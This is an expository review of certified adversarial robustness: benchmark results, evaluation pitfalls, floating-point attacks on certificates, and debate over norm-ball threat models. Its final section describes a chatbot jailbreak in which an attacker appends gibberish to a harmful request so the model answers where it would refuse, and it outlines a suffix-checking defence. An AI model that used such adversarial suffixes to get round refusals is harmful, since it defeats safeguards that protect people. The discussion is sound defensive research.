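| ImageNet, L2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2026 | deterministic | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, L2 1 | LipNeXt, trained for this radius | 2026 | deterministic | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, L2 0.14 | Smoothing with a ResNet-50 (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | 2026 | probabilistic | at least 56.1% | 56.1% |
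| ImageNet, L2 0.5 | Diffusion smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 2025 | probabilistic | at least 74% | 74%, on 100 images |

The L-infinity rows do not show the best known results. The first follows from an L2 certificate of radius 0.5, which also covers L-infinity changes of up to 2/255. It still beats the 50.0% that Gowal and colleagues reached in 2018 with interval training and an exact solver. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* claims the best certified accuracy to date on several L-infinity benchmarks. Its method trains a certifiable network to match an adversarially trained teacher's class probabilities. In a like-for-like test, this gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching the teacher's internal features.

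LipNeXt comes close to the first row without any L-infinity training. It certifies 55.8% of images at an L2 radius of 108/255, which guarantees an L-infinity radius of 1.95/255, just short of the usual budget. Its clean accuracy is 14 points higher than the first row's. Certifying 8/255 this way would require an L2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest in these tests, so L-infinity training is much more important at that budget. Progress there has been slow, and Gowal and colleagues had already certified 32.0% of images in 2018.

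On ImageNet, smoothing certifies about 15 percentage points more images than LipNeXt at almost the same radius (36/255 is 0.141), though smoothing's guarantee is only probabilistic.

### The gap to empirical scores

Defences without proofs are usually compared on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. According to Mangal and colleagues, AutoAttack combines two versions of projected gradient descent with two other attacks. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, citing a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues. The certified figure in the table for the same budget is 36.3%.

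Loose proofs explain only part of this gap of about 38 points. The certified network classifies 51.8% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy couldn't exceed 51.8% even with a perfect verifier. At least 22 points of the gap therefore come from the network being a weaker classifier.

Another part comes from data and compute. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated from a fitted scaling law that their approach levels off at about 90%, and that closing the remaining gap would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times more.

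The best empirical score and the best certified score belong to different networks, so they bound different quantities. For the LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10, the true robust accuracy at radius 36/255 must be between 81.7% and 92.7%, whatever new attacks are invented. For the adversarially trained network, 74% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

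Smoothing certificates have an error rate of usually at most 0.1% per image, which inflates certified accuracy by at most 0.1 points on average, too little to affect most rankings. The choice of test images has a much larger effect. Mangal and colleagues note that smoothing papers typically use 1% of the ImageNet validation set because each certificate takes so long. LipNeXt can be tested on every image, but Hedayatnia and colleagues' 74% comes from just 100 images, so by the sampling bound above, the true figure could be as low as 62%.

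Reducing the number of classes also raises scores. Hu and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt design on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on a random selection of 400. At a radius of 1, its certified accuracy was 21.1% with 1,000 classes and 30.0% with 400.

Extra training data can be worth more than a new method. These are the CIFAR-10 results of Hu and colleagues for LipNeXt and for an earlier network with BRO layers, with and without synthetic images:

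| Network | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO, 68 million parameters | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |

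The older BRO network trained with extra data beats every LipNeXt network trained without it. When both are trained with extra data, LipNeXt leads by less than one percentage point in certified accuracy, although its network is almost four times as large. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

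The same problem affects the ImageNet comparison. Hu and colleagues report a lead of 3 percentage points over earlier work at a radius of 36/255. But a BRO network trained with synthetic images reached 40.7%, half a point below the larger LipNeXt, which was trained without them. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt leads by 8 points, but it has 2 billion parameters and the network it is compared with has 51 million.

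The radius affects the ranking too. Without synthetic images, the larger LipNeXt beats the smaller one at 36/255 but loses to it at 108/255. Researchers who work on Lipschitz networks usually report results at 36/255, while those who work on smoothing often report them at 1. Hu and colleagues trained one ImageNet network for 36/255 and another for 1, so a developer who deploys one of them doesn't get both the first network's clean accuracy of 57.0% and the second's certified accuracy at radius 1.

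A low score may also reflect a mismatch between the network and the certifier. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, a certifier based on linear programming scored 88% on a network trained to suit it, but only 42% on a network with the same architecture trained for a different kind of certifier. The second network may be just as robust, since the certifier is incomplete.

An exact verifier's time limit affects the score, because an image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time on it. In the test with ten images, a longer limit could raise the score from 40% to 60% without any change to the model. The effect on rankings can be small for networks trained to be easy to verify, as Kaulen and colleagues found when they shortened their limit.

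### Average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often summarise a model by its average certified radius, the mean radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. This avoids choosing a budget. However, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius.

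A model that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image can get a large average certified radius under randomized smoothing, although it has learned nothing. It is right on a tenth of the images and gives the same answer for every noisy copy. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image and noise level σ, each correctly classified image gets a radius of 3.81σ. Misclassified images count as zero, so the average over the test set is 0.38σ. Because noise never changes the model's answer, its developer can choose any σ, and σ = 10 gives an average radius of 3.8.

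Sun and colleagues also prove that the average certified radius is extremely sensitive to improvements on easy images, because an image's radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(p), rises steeply as the vote share p approaches 1. Raising an easy image from 99% to 99.9% of the votes adds 0.76σ to its radius. Raising a hard image from 50% to 78% adds the same amount, and also gives a useful certificate to an image that had none.

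The ranking can even depend on the number of noisy copies. Suppose model A gets unanimous votes on half of the images, model B gets 95% of the votes on nine-tenths of them, and each model misclassifies the rest.

| Noisy copies per image | Average radius of A | Average radius of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23σ | 1.29σ |
| 100,000 | 1.91σ | 1.46σ |

Model B ranks above model A with 1,000 copies but below it with 100,000, although neither model has changed. At a budget of σ, certified accuracy is 50% for A and 90% for B in both cases.

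Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods raised the average certified radius but consistently made models less robust on hard images. To show how much the average can be raised this way, they discarded hard images during training, weighted images by their approximate certified radius, and optimised heavily on easy images. Their model reached the best average radius on CIFAR-10 at the time, without being trained for robustness on the full dataset.

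One proposal is to report the distribution of vote shares across the test set instead. From that distribution and the noise level σ, readers can calculate the certified accuracy at any radius and for any number of noisy copies. The distribution also shows whether an improvement comes from easy images or hard ones.

### Controlled comparisons and the verification competition

Training all the methods in the same framework helps separate the effect of a method from the effect of its set-up. *CTBENCH* does this for deterministic certified training against L-infinity perturbations, and its code, hyperparameters and trained models are public. It found that certified training makes the loss surface less fragmented, with fewer separate pieces near an input. Networks trained with different methods also tend to make the same mistakes. A small set of difficult images may therefore limit all of these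 methods, and a gain of a point or two can come from the few images on which they differ. Certified networks also performed well on some ordinary kinds of image corruption.

CTBENCH compares ways of training networks, while the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verification programs on fixed networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, whose results the organisers presented in July 2026. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A typical task is to show that an image classifier's answer stays the same for all L-infinity changes up to ε. The benchmarks also include transformers that classify images, malware detectors, and controllers with safety requirements.

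The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The time limits for the tasks in one benchmark can total at most six hours. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing that an unresolved property holds therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives every benchmark equal weight.

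α,β-CROWN came first among the thirteen tools in the final ranking, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer solver.

This result shows which tool can settle the most questions about a given set of networks. It doesn't show which networks are most robust, because a tool earns as many points for disproving robustness as for proving it. The organisers have no list of correct answers, so if two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. The organisers therefore don't penalise a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample.

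### Proofs over real numbers and programs that round

A score is only as reliable as the program that computes it. Most certificates are theorems about real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation. Single precision, the 32-bit format common in neural networks, keeps about seven significant digits. Between 8,388,608 and 16,777,216, it can represent only whole numbers.

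Take a model with one input x between 0 and 1 that computes

f(x) = (x + 8,388,608) − 8,388,608

and predicts the positive class if f is above 0. Over the real numbers, f(x) is simply x, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certified radius at x = 0.8 is 0.8. In single precision, 8,388,608.8 rounds to 8,388,609 and the output is 1. At x = 0.4, the sum rounds down to 8,388,608 and the output is 0. The prediction has changed at a distance of 0.4, well inside the certified radius.

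Real networks rarely contain such extreme constants, but they add up thousands of products, and each operation can introduce a rounding error. An attacker can search near the edge of the certified radius for inputs on which these errors combine to change the prediction. Jin and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2022 and proposed interval arithmetic with sound rounding as the remedy.

With sound rounding, the certifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To check all inputs within 0.4 of 0.8 in the example, it starts with the interval from 0.4 to 1. After the addition, the lower end rounds down to 8,388,608 and the upper end is 8,388,609. The final interval runs from 0 to 1, and because its lower end isn't positive, the certifier correctly issues no certificate. The interval contains every output the deployed model can produce, because ordinary rounding always gives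 one of the two neighbouring numbers. A Lipschitz certifier can do the same by allowing for rounding errors in the scores, then rounding the margin down, the Lipschitz constant up and the resulting radius down.

The certifier must analyse operations in the order the deployed model performs them. If it rearranged the example as x + (8,388,608 − 8,388,608), it would compute a lower bound of 0.4 and certify the prediction, but the certificate would hold only for the rearranged program. Different hardware and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders, so changing either can invalidate a proof. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for Lipschitz certificates.

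The verification competition faces the same difficulty when it checks counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the task's limits slightly, within a set tolerance. This effectively changed the question, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to meet the limits exactly and ran it through a fixed version of the reference software. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference software also rounds, and results very close to a decision boundary can still depend on how it runs the network.

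## Why the norm ball is the yardstick, and the case against it

All of these scores measure resistance to an attacker whose changes to the input must stay inside a norm ball. The original reason for this limit was that people often can't see a very small change to an image, so it shouldn't affect a model's output. Researchers have since given other reasons for scoring certified methods this way, and critics object to each.

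### A proof needs a defined set

A certificate is a statement about every input in a set, so the set must be defined exactly. A norm bound determines whether any given image is in the set, unlike a criterion such as "looks the same to a person". Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can specify similarity of meaning precisely enough to use it in a proof.

A developer could train a second network to judge whether two images look alike, and try to certify the classifier on every image that this network accepts. But Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker could fool both networks at once. If an altered photograph looks unchanged to people but the second network rates it as different, the certificate doesn't cover it, even though the developer wanted to rule out such attacks.

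Fixed formulas for visual similarity have problems too. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, looked at the structural similarity index, which gives identical images a score of 1. A picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against a slightly shifted copy. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face, but 0.87 against a noisy copy of itself.

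The need for a precise set doesn't single out norm balls, because "all rotations of up to 10 degrees" is just as precise as "all perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5". The early case for the L-infinity norm was that digital sensors don't record changes smaller than one brightness step. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", because people also notice how many pixels have changed. The sensor argument supports a budget of less than 1/255 for 8-bit images, but the larger of the usual CIFAR-10 budgets is 8/255. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, by Sen, Zhu and colleagues, traces the popular measures largely to "mathematical convenience".

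### What people see inside the ball

A norm that stands in for appearance should place images that look alike close together, and images that are close together should look alike. Sharif and colleagues show that small rotations and shifts violate the first condition. Such changes turned two CIFAR-10 images into adversarial examples that still looked like the originals but were at least 15.83 away in L2 distance and 0.87 in L-infinity distance, about 30 times the usual budgets of 0.5 and 8/255.

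Which images count as close depends on the norm. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists pairs of MNIST images from different classes that are unusually close, including a 7 and a 9 with an L2 distance of 3.21. Turning 600 black background pixels dark grey, at 20% brightness, moves an image by 4.9 in L2 distance and leaves the digit easy to read. The 7 is therefore closer to the 9 than to a copy of itself on a grey background. By L-infinity distance, the grey copy is closer, at 0.2 compared with 0.996 for the 9. Goodfellow concludes that norms are convenient to study, but that some are better than others at identifying images that should share a label.

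To test whether images within a small distance look alike, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked them to choose the best of ten labels for each image. Each person saw 25 images of one kind:

- unaltered images
- images altered to fool a neural network but not people
- images altered by about the same amount to fool both.

One group of people saw the originals and another saw the altered versions. If the groups disagreed about the label, the two versions must have looked different. The target networks were adversarially trained models from Madry and colleagues, among the most robust at the time. The researchers ran one study for each of three distance measures, including L0, which counts changed pixels.

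| Distance from the original | Images | People's accuracy on unaltered images | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4% to 5% of pixels | 75 from MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 100 from CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 100 from CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last column shows that a norm limit alone doesn't keep an image recognisable. People were also less sure of their answers to the CIFAR-10 images in that column. In the L2 study, their average confidence fell from 4.31 to 2.97 on a five-point scale.

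However, these budgets are much larger than the ones certified methods use on CIFAR-10. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual 0.5, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds. Their results are a strong objection to treating any norm limit as a guarantee that images look alike, but they don't show that people misread images within the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. Correct labels also don't show that a change is invisible, since a person can recognise a ship in a visibly damaged photograph.

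### When the correct label changes within the budget

If a small perturbation changes what an image shows, the model should change its prediction. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies attacks that change the true label but not the model's prediction.

The experiment used MNIST and a model with 87% certified accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. That budget lets an attacker fade a white stroke to 60% brightness and draw a new one at 40%, which is sometimes enough to turn one digit into another. The researchers altered digits within the budget, some automatically and some by hand, and asked 40 people to label them. The model agreed with the people on 63% of the automatically altered digits and on only 12% of the handmade ones.

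The certificates were valid because the predictions stayed constant throughout the ball, but in these cases the prediction should have changed. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack only if the correct label stays the same within the budget, and it doesn't at 0.4 on MNIST. The MNIST classes are also too close together for a budget that large.

Training for robustness can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that MNIST models trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples were more vulnerable to perturbations that change an image's correct label. If the perturbation budget is too large, a method can therefore rank higher by training models to ignore such changes.

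MNIST is an extreme case because its images are simple and its budgets are large. On CIFAR-10, the closest training images of different classes are more than three times as far apart as a budget of 8/255 requires. This separation makes label changes much less likely but doesn't rule them out, because an altered image can look like another class without being near any image in the dataset.

The experiment also shows why researchers can't enlarge the ball to cover every attack that people would overlook. The same radius has to suit every image, and a radius large enough to include a slight rotation would also include images of other objects. Sharif and colleagues consider choosing a separate threshold for each image, but that would require a reliable way to set thresholds automatically. In deployment, the defender would also have to set the threshold from the received input, which the attacker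 may have altered.

### A shared set for comparison

Researchers can rank two certified methods only if both give proofs for the same set of perturbations. If every paper chose its own set, a better score might only reflect a weaker attacker. The norm ball makes scores comparable when papers use the same norm, perturbation budget and test images.

Even critics of the norm ball accept that stating the rules has a further benefit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, discuss detectors that looked successful until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks specifically against them. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules about whether the attacker can respond to the defence might have prevented this cycle.

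But any fixed and widely used set would make methods comparable, so comparability is a reason to keep a standard, whatever it is. Comparability also helps researchers more than people who deploy models. Cullen and colleagues note that a certified radius of 2 means little without knowledge of the data, because every other clean input might lie within that distance in one dataset and none might in another. They call for tests on more varied data and for information that helps users interpret a radius. A ranking on CIFAR-10 provides neither, though researchers can still use it to tell which of two proof techniques is better.

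### Small changes as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues describe norm-bounded robustness as a minimal requirement for using models where security is critical. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel to any value, so they can make all the small changes in the ball and many larger ones. If attacks within the ball reduce a model's accuracy to 20%, the uploader can therefore reduce it to 20% or lower.

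This argument works better for attacks than for certificates. A successful attack shows that a model fails the requirement, but low certified accuracy may only mean that the proof was loose. High certified accuracy shows that the model meets the minimum, but it doesn't limit what the uploader can achieve with larger changes.

The argument also assumes that real attackers can make every change in the ball, but many can't. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign can change a few pixels completely but can't shift every pixel by a chosen fraction of a brightness step. On a CIFAR-10 image, a sticker covering 10 pixels can cause a change with an L2 norm of 5.5, which is 11 times the usual budget. A model might resist stickers and fail in the norm ball, or the reverse. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the threat model places limits on attackers that real ones don't face, and that it also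 gives them complete control over the input.

Gilmer and colleagues ask which real attackers have to keep their changes small. They sort attackers by what the attacker can submit and by whether the attacker has to start from a given input.

| What the attacker may submit | Given starting point? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that no person can detect | yes | The case that norm balls are supposed to represent |
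| Any change that preserves the content | yes | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems genuine | no | Audio that sounds like an advertisement but gives a command to a voice assistant |
| Anything with the required content | no | Malware that still does its job |
| Anything at all | no | A command to a voice assistant when no listener would become suspicious |

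Viewers of an illegal stream of a boxing match know it is a copy and don't mind if somebody has cropped it or filmed it from a television screen, and people do make such obvious changes in practice. Somebody who posts an intimate image to harass its subject needs the person to be recognisable, but doesn't need viewers to believe that the image is unaltered. In both cases the attacker can make changes far outside the norm ball.

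Similarity to an original matters only if somebody can compare the two. A person who wears a mask to fool a face-recognition gate needs to look like an ordinary visitor, and a guard has no reason to care how much the mask differs from the face underneath. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask anyone who proposes a threat model for security to give at least one convincing example of an attacker it fits. They call their own scenarios sketches, and they exempt some earlier work from their criticism, such as a spam-filter study that had a realistic reason to limit the number of changes.

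Mangal and colleagues don't offer an attacker who has to stay inside the norm ball. They defend it with the minimum-requirement argument and by pointing to benefits that don't depend on an attacker. They argue that if a meaningless change to the pixels alters a prediction, the model must be using features that have nothing to do with the object. They also cite studies that link norm-bounded robustness to better transfer learning, better handling of unfamiliar data and predictions that are easier to interpret. Gilmer and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can be studied for reasons other than security, but suggest separate metrics for those purposes. For example, a developer who wants better transfer learning can measure it directly, whereas certified accuracy is at most an indirect sign of it.

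### From pixel values to angles

A set of rotated images doesn't form a norm ball in pixel space, but the methods for norm balls can still help. Mangal and colleagues cite work that describes a rotation by its parameters and puts the limit on those. For a flat image, the only parameter is the angle θ, so the certifier has to show that

F(rotate(x, θ)) = F(x) for every θ between −10 and 10 degrees.

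This range is a one-dimensional ball. A certifier based on bound propagation can cut it into 2,000 steps of 0.01 degrees, compute the interval of values each pixel takes during each step, and pass those intervals through the network. Splitting is practical because there is only one parameter, whereas halving the interval of every entry in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² cases.

Randomized smoothing also works for rotations. The system classifies the image at many random angles and takes a vote. If two rotations in a row have the same effect as one rotation by the sum of the angles, an attack only shifts the centre of the random angles, and the usual formula gives a radius in degrees. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 90% of the votes for one class, the radius is 12.8 degrees. The 1/√d loss that limits smoothing against L-infinity attacks doesn't arise. The proof is harder for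 real images because rotating one means calculating new pixel values from neighbouring ones. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 therefore isn't quite the same as rotating by 30, and the certifier also has to bound the difference.

These methods are a good reason to develop proof techniques on norm balls first, but certified accuracy in a norm ball still doesn't measure resistance to rotation, which needs its own proof. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that norm-bounded robustness can improve other kinds of robustness, but Sharif and colleagues cite a study by Engstrom and colleagues in which leading norm-bounded defences failed against rotations and shifts. Each new proof also covers only the changes that somebody thought to describe, and the people who stream boxing matches can combine cropping, refilming and noise.

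### Certified images from outside the ball

An attacker can also exploit the difference between "small in norm" and "hard to notice". In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made visually subtle changes to images that were larger than the certified radius. Certified classifiers mislabelled the altered images and issued certificates for the wrong labels. In one case, the certified radius was 0.24 for the altered image and 0.13 for the original. The method worked against randomized smoothing, which gives L2 certificates, and Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a network with L-infinity certificates from interval bounds.

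The certificates were still correct. A radius of 0.24 at the altered image means the model gives the same label to every image within 0.24 of it. The original image was farther away than that, so the certificate didn't apply to it.

On CIFAR-10, the altered images had a larger average radius than the originals at all four noise levels (0.65 compared with 0.47 at σ = 0.5). On ImageNet, the two averages were almost equal at the lowest noise level, and the altered images had smaller radii at the other two (an average of 0.38 compared with 0.61 at σ = 0.5). But these radii were still positive, and the CIFAR-10 results show that a large radius is no evidence that an image is genuine. A defender therefore can't detect such attacks by rejecting inputs with small radii.

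Ghiasi and colleagues accept that their attack doesn't invalidate the certificates, but they warn against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct. The attack also weakens the original motivation for the norm ball. If the aim is to protect against changes that people overlook, these images should count as failures, but the standard benchmark excludes them because the changes exceed the norm bound.

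### What "guaranteed" suggests

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified defences may provide "more security theater than actual security" because of how researchers present the results. Words such as "certified" and "guaranteed" suggest protection in all circumstances, but the proof shows only that the prediction stays constant within a given radius under one norm. A company that believes its model is certifiably robust might see no need for other security measures or further improvements to the model.

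Cullen and colleagues compare robustness certificates to differential privacy, where a mathematical guarantee can become advertising if companies aren't open about its limits. Researchers in that field have begun to study how explanations of the guarantee affect what users expect. Cullen and colleagues want similar research on robustness certificates, and for researchers to present certificates as limited assurances tied to a threat model, a perturbation bound and a data distribution.

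Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that any improvement makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete. They agree, but think the false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. The second is that researchers aren't responsible for these misunderstandings, because current systems are for technical users and later work can make them suitable for everyone else. Cullen and colleagues answer that technical users also need to know the limits, and that others in an organisation may overestimate a certificate if nobody explains it.

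The first reply is stronger than they allow. Whether false confidence does more harm than the proof does good depends on how people behave, and they support their prediction mainly with the comparison to privacy. Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023 that few practitioners had adopted certified defences and that companies were willing to deploy models with known vulnerabilities. If that is still so, few deployers have a certificate to be overconfident about. The advice on wording is sound either way, and following it takes only a sentence, such as "No change with an L2 norm of up to 0.5 can alter this prediction, which may be wrong", in place of "guaranteed robust".

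### Text and language models

Norm balls suit inputs made of numbers that can change slightly. Some language model inputs are like this, such as the packet sizes in Li's descriptions of network traffic. Many newer models also accept images, and the pixel budgets apply to these as they do to any others. Mangal and colleagues note that large multimodal models are still vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

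A norm ball can't be applied directly to ordinary text, because a language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and adding 0.03 to a word has no meaning. The model converts each token into a vector, so a certifier could put a norm ball around these vectors, but almost every point in the ball would correspond to no text. A ball too small to reach any other token's vector covers no change that a person could type, while a larger one may include a word with a different meaning. Neither can cover an inserted word, because the longer text has more vectors than the original and adding a perturbation δ doesn't change the number of vectors.

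Mangal and colleagues hope that transformers with a known Lipschitz constant could bring some security guarantees to language models. Such a constant would bound the effect of small changes to the vectors, but proofs about typed attacks would need more than that bound.

The usual alternative is edit distance, the number of tokens an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Cullen and colleagues mention it as a threat model for sequence classifiers that needs its own certificates. Edit distance is symmetric, which a deployment check relies on. If three edits turn one text into another, three edits can turn it back. But the sets of texts within a given edit distance are large, because replacing or inserting words can turn one short message into billions of texts.

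The assumption that the correct label stays the same is also much harder to defend for text than for images. A budget of 8/255 seems too small to turn one CIFAR-10 object into another, but the smallest text budget, a single edit, is enough to insert "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning. If a classifier judges whether reviews are positive, a certificate that its prediction won't change after one insertion can therefore guarantee a mistake. The assumption is safer for tasks that depend on the text as a whole, such as sorting news articles by topic. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified this task against one and three inserted words.

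Attacks on chatbots are even further from the standard threat model. Mangal and colleagues describe one in which an attacker adds gibberish to a harmful request and the chatbot answers it instead of refusing. The attacker writes the entire prompt and doesn't need to hide the gibberish. In Gilmer and colleagues' classification, this attacker has to include some content but is otherwise free. Twenty tokens of gibberish are also a large change by the standard of current text certificates.

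A proof is still possible if the attacker's options are narrow enough. Suppose the attacker can only add up to 20 tokens at the end of a request. The original must then be one of 21 texts: the prompt as received, or the prompt with between 1 and 20 tokens removed from the end. A system can run a filter on all 21 and refuse the prompt if any are flagged. If the filter flags the original request, no such suffix can get it through. This requires 21 runs of the filter and causes more false alarms, since a harmless prompt now has 21 chances to trigger one. If the attacker can insert the 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, there are up to about 5 × 10²⁰ possible originals, which is too many to check.

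What to prove about the output is also less clear for a chatbot than for a classifier, where "the prediction stays the same" has a clear meaning. A chatbot can give the same answer in many different words, so a proof that the wording never changes would be much stricter than necessary. A proof that the answer stays harmless would need a mathematical definition of "harmless". A second model could act as the judge, but an attacker may be able to fool it too, as with judging whether images look alike.
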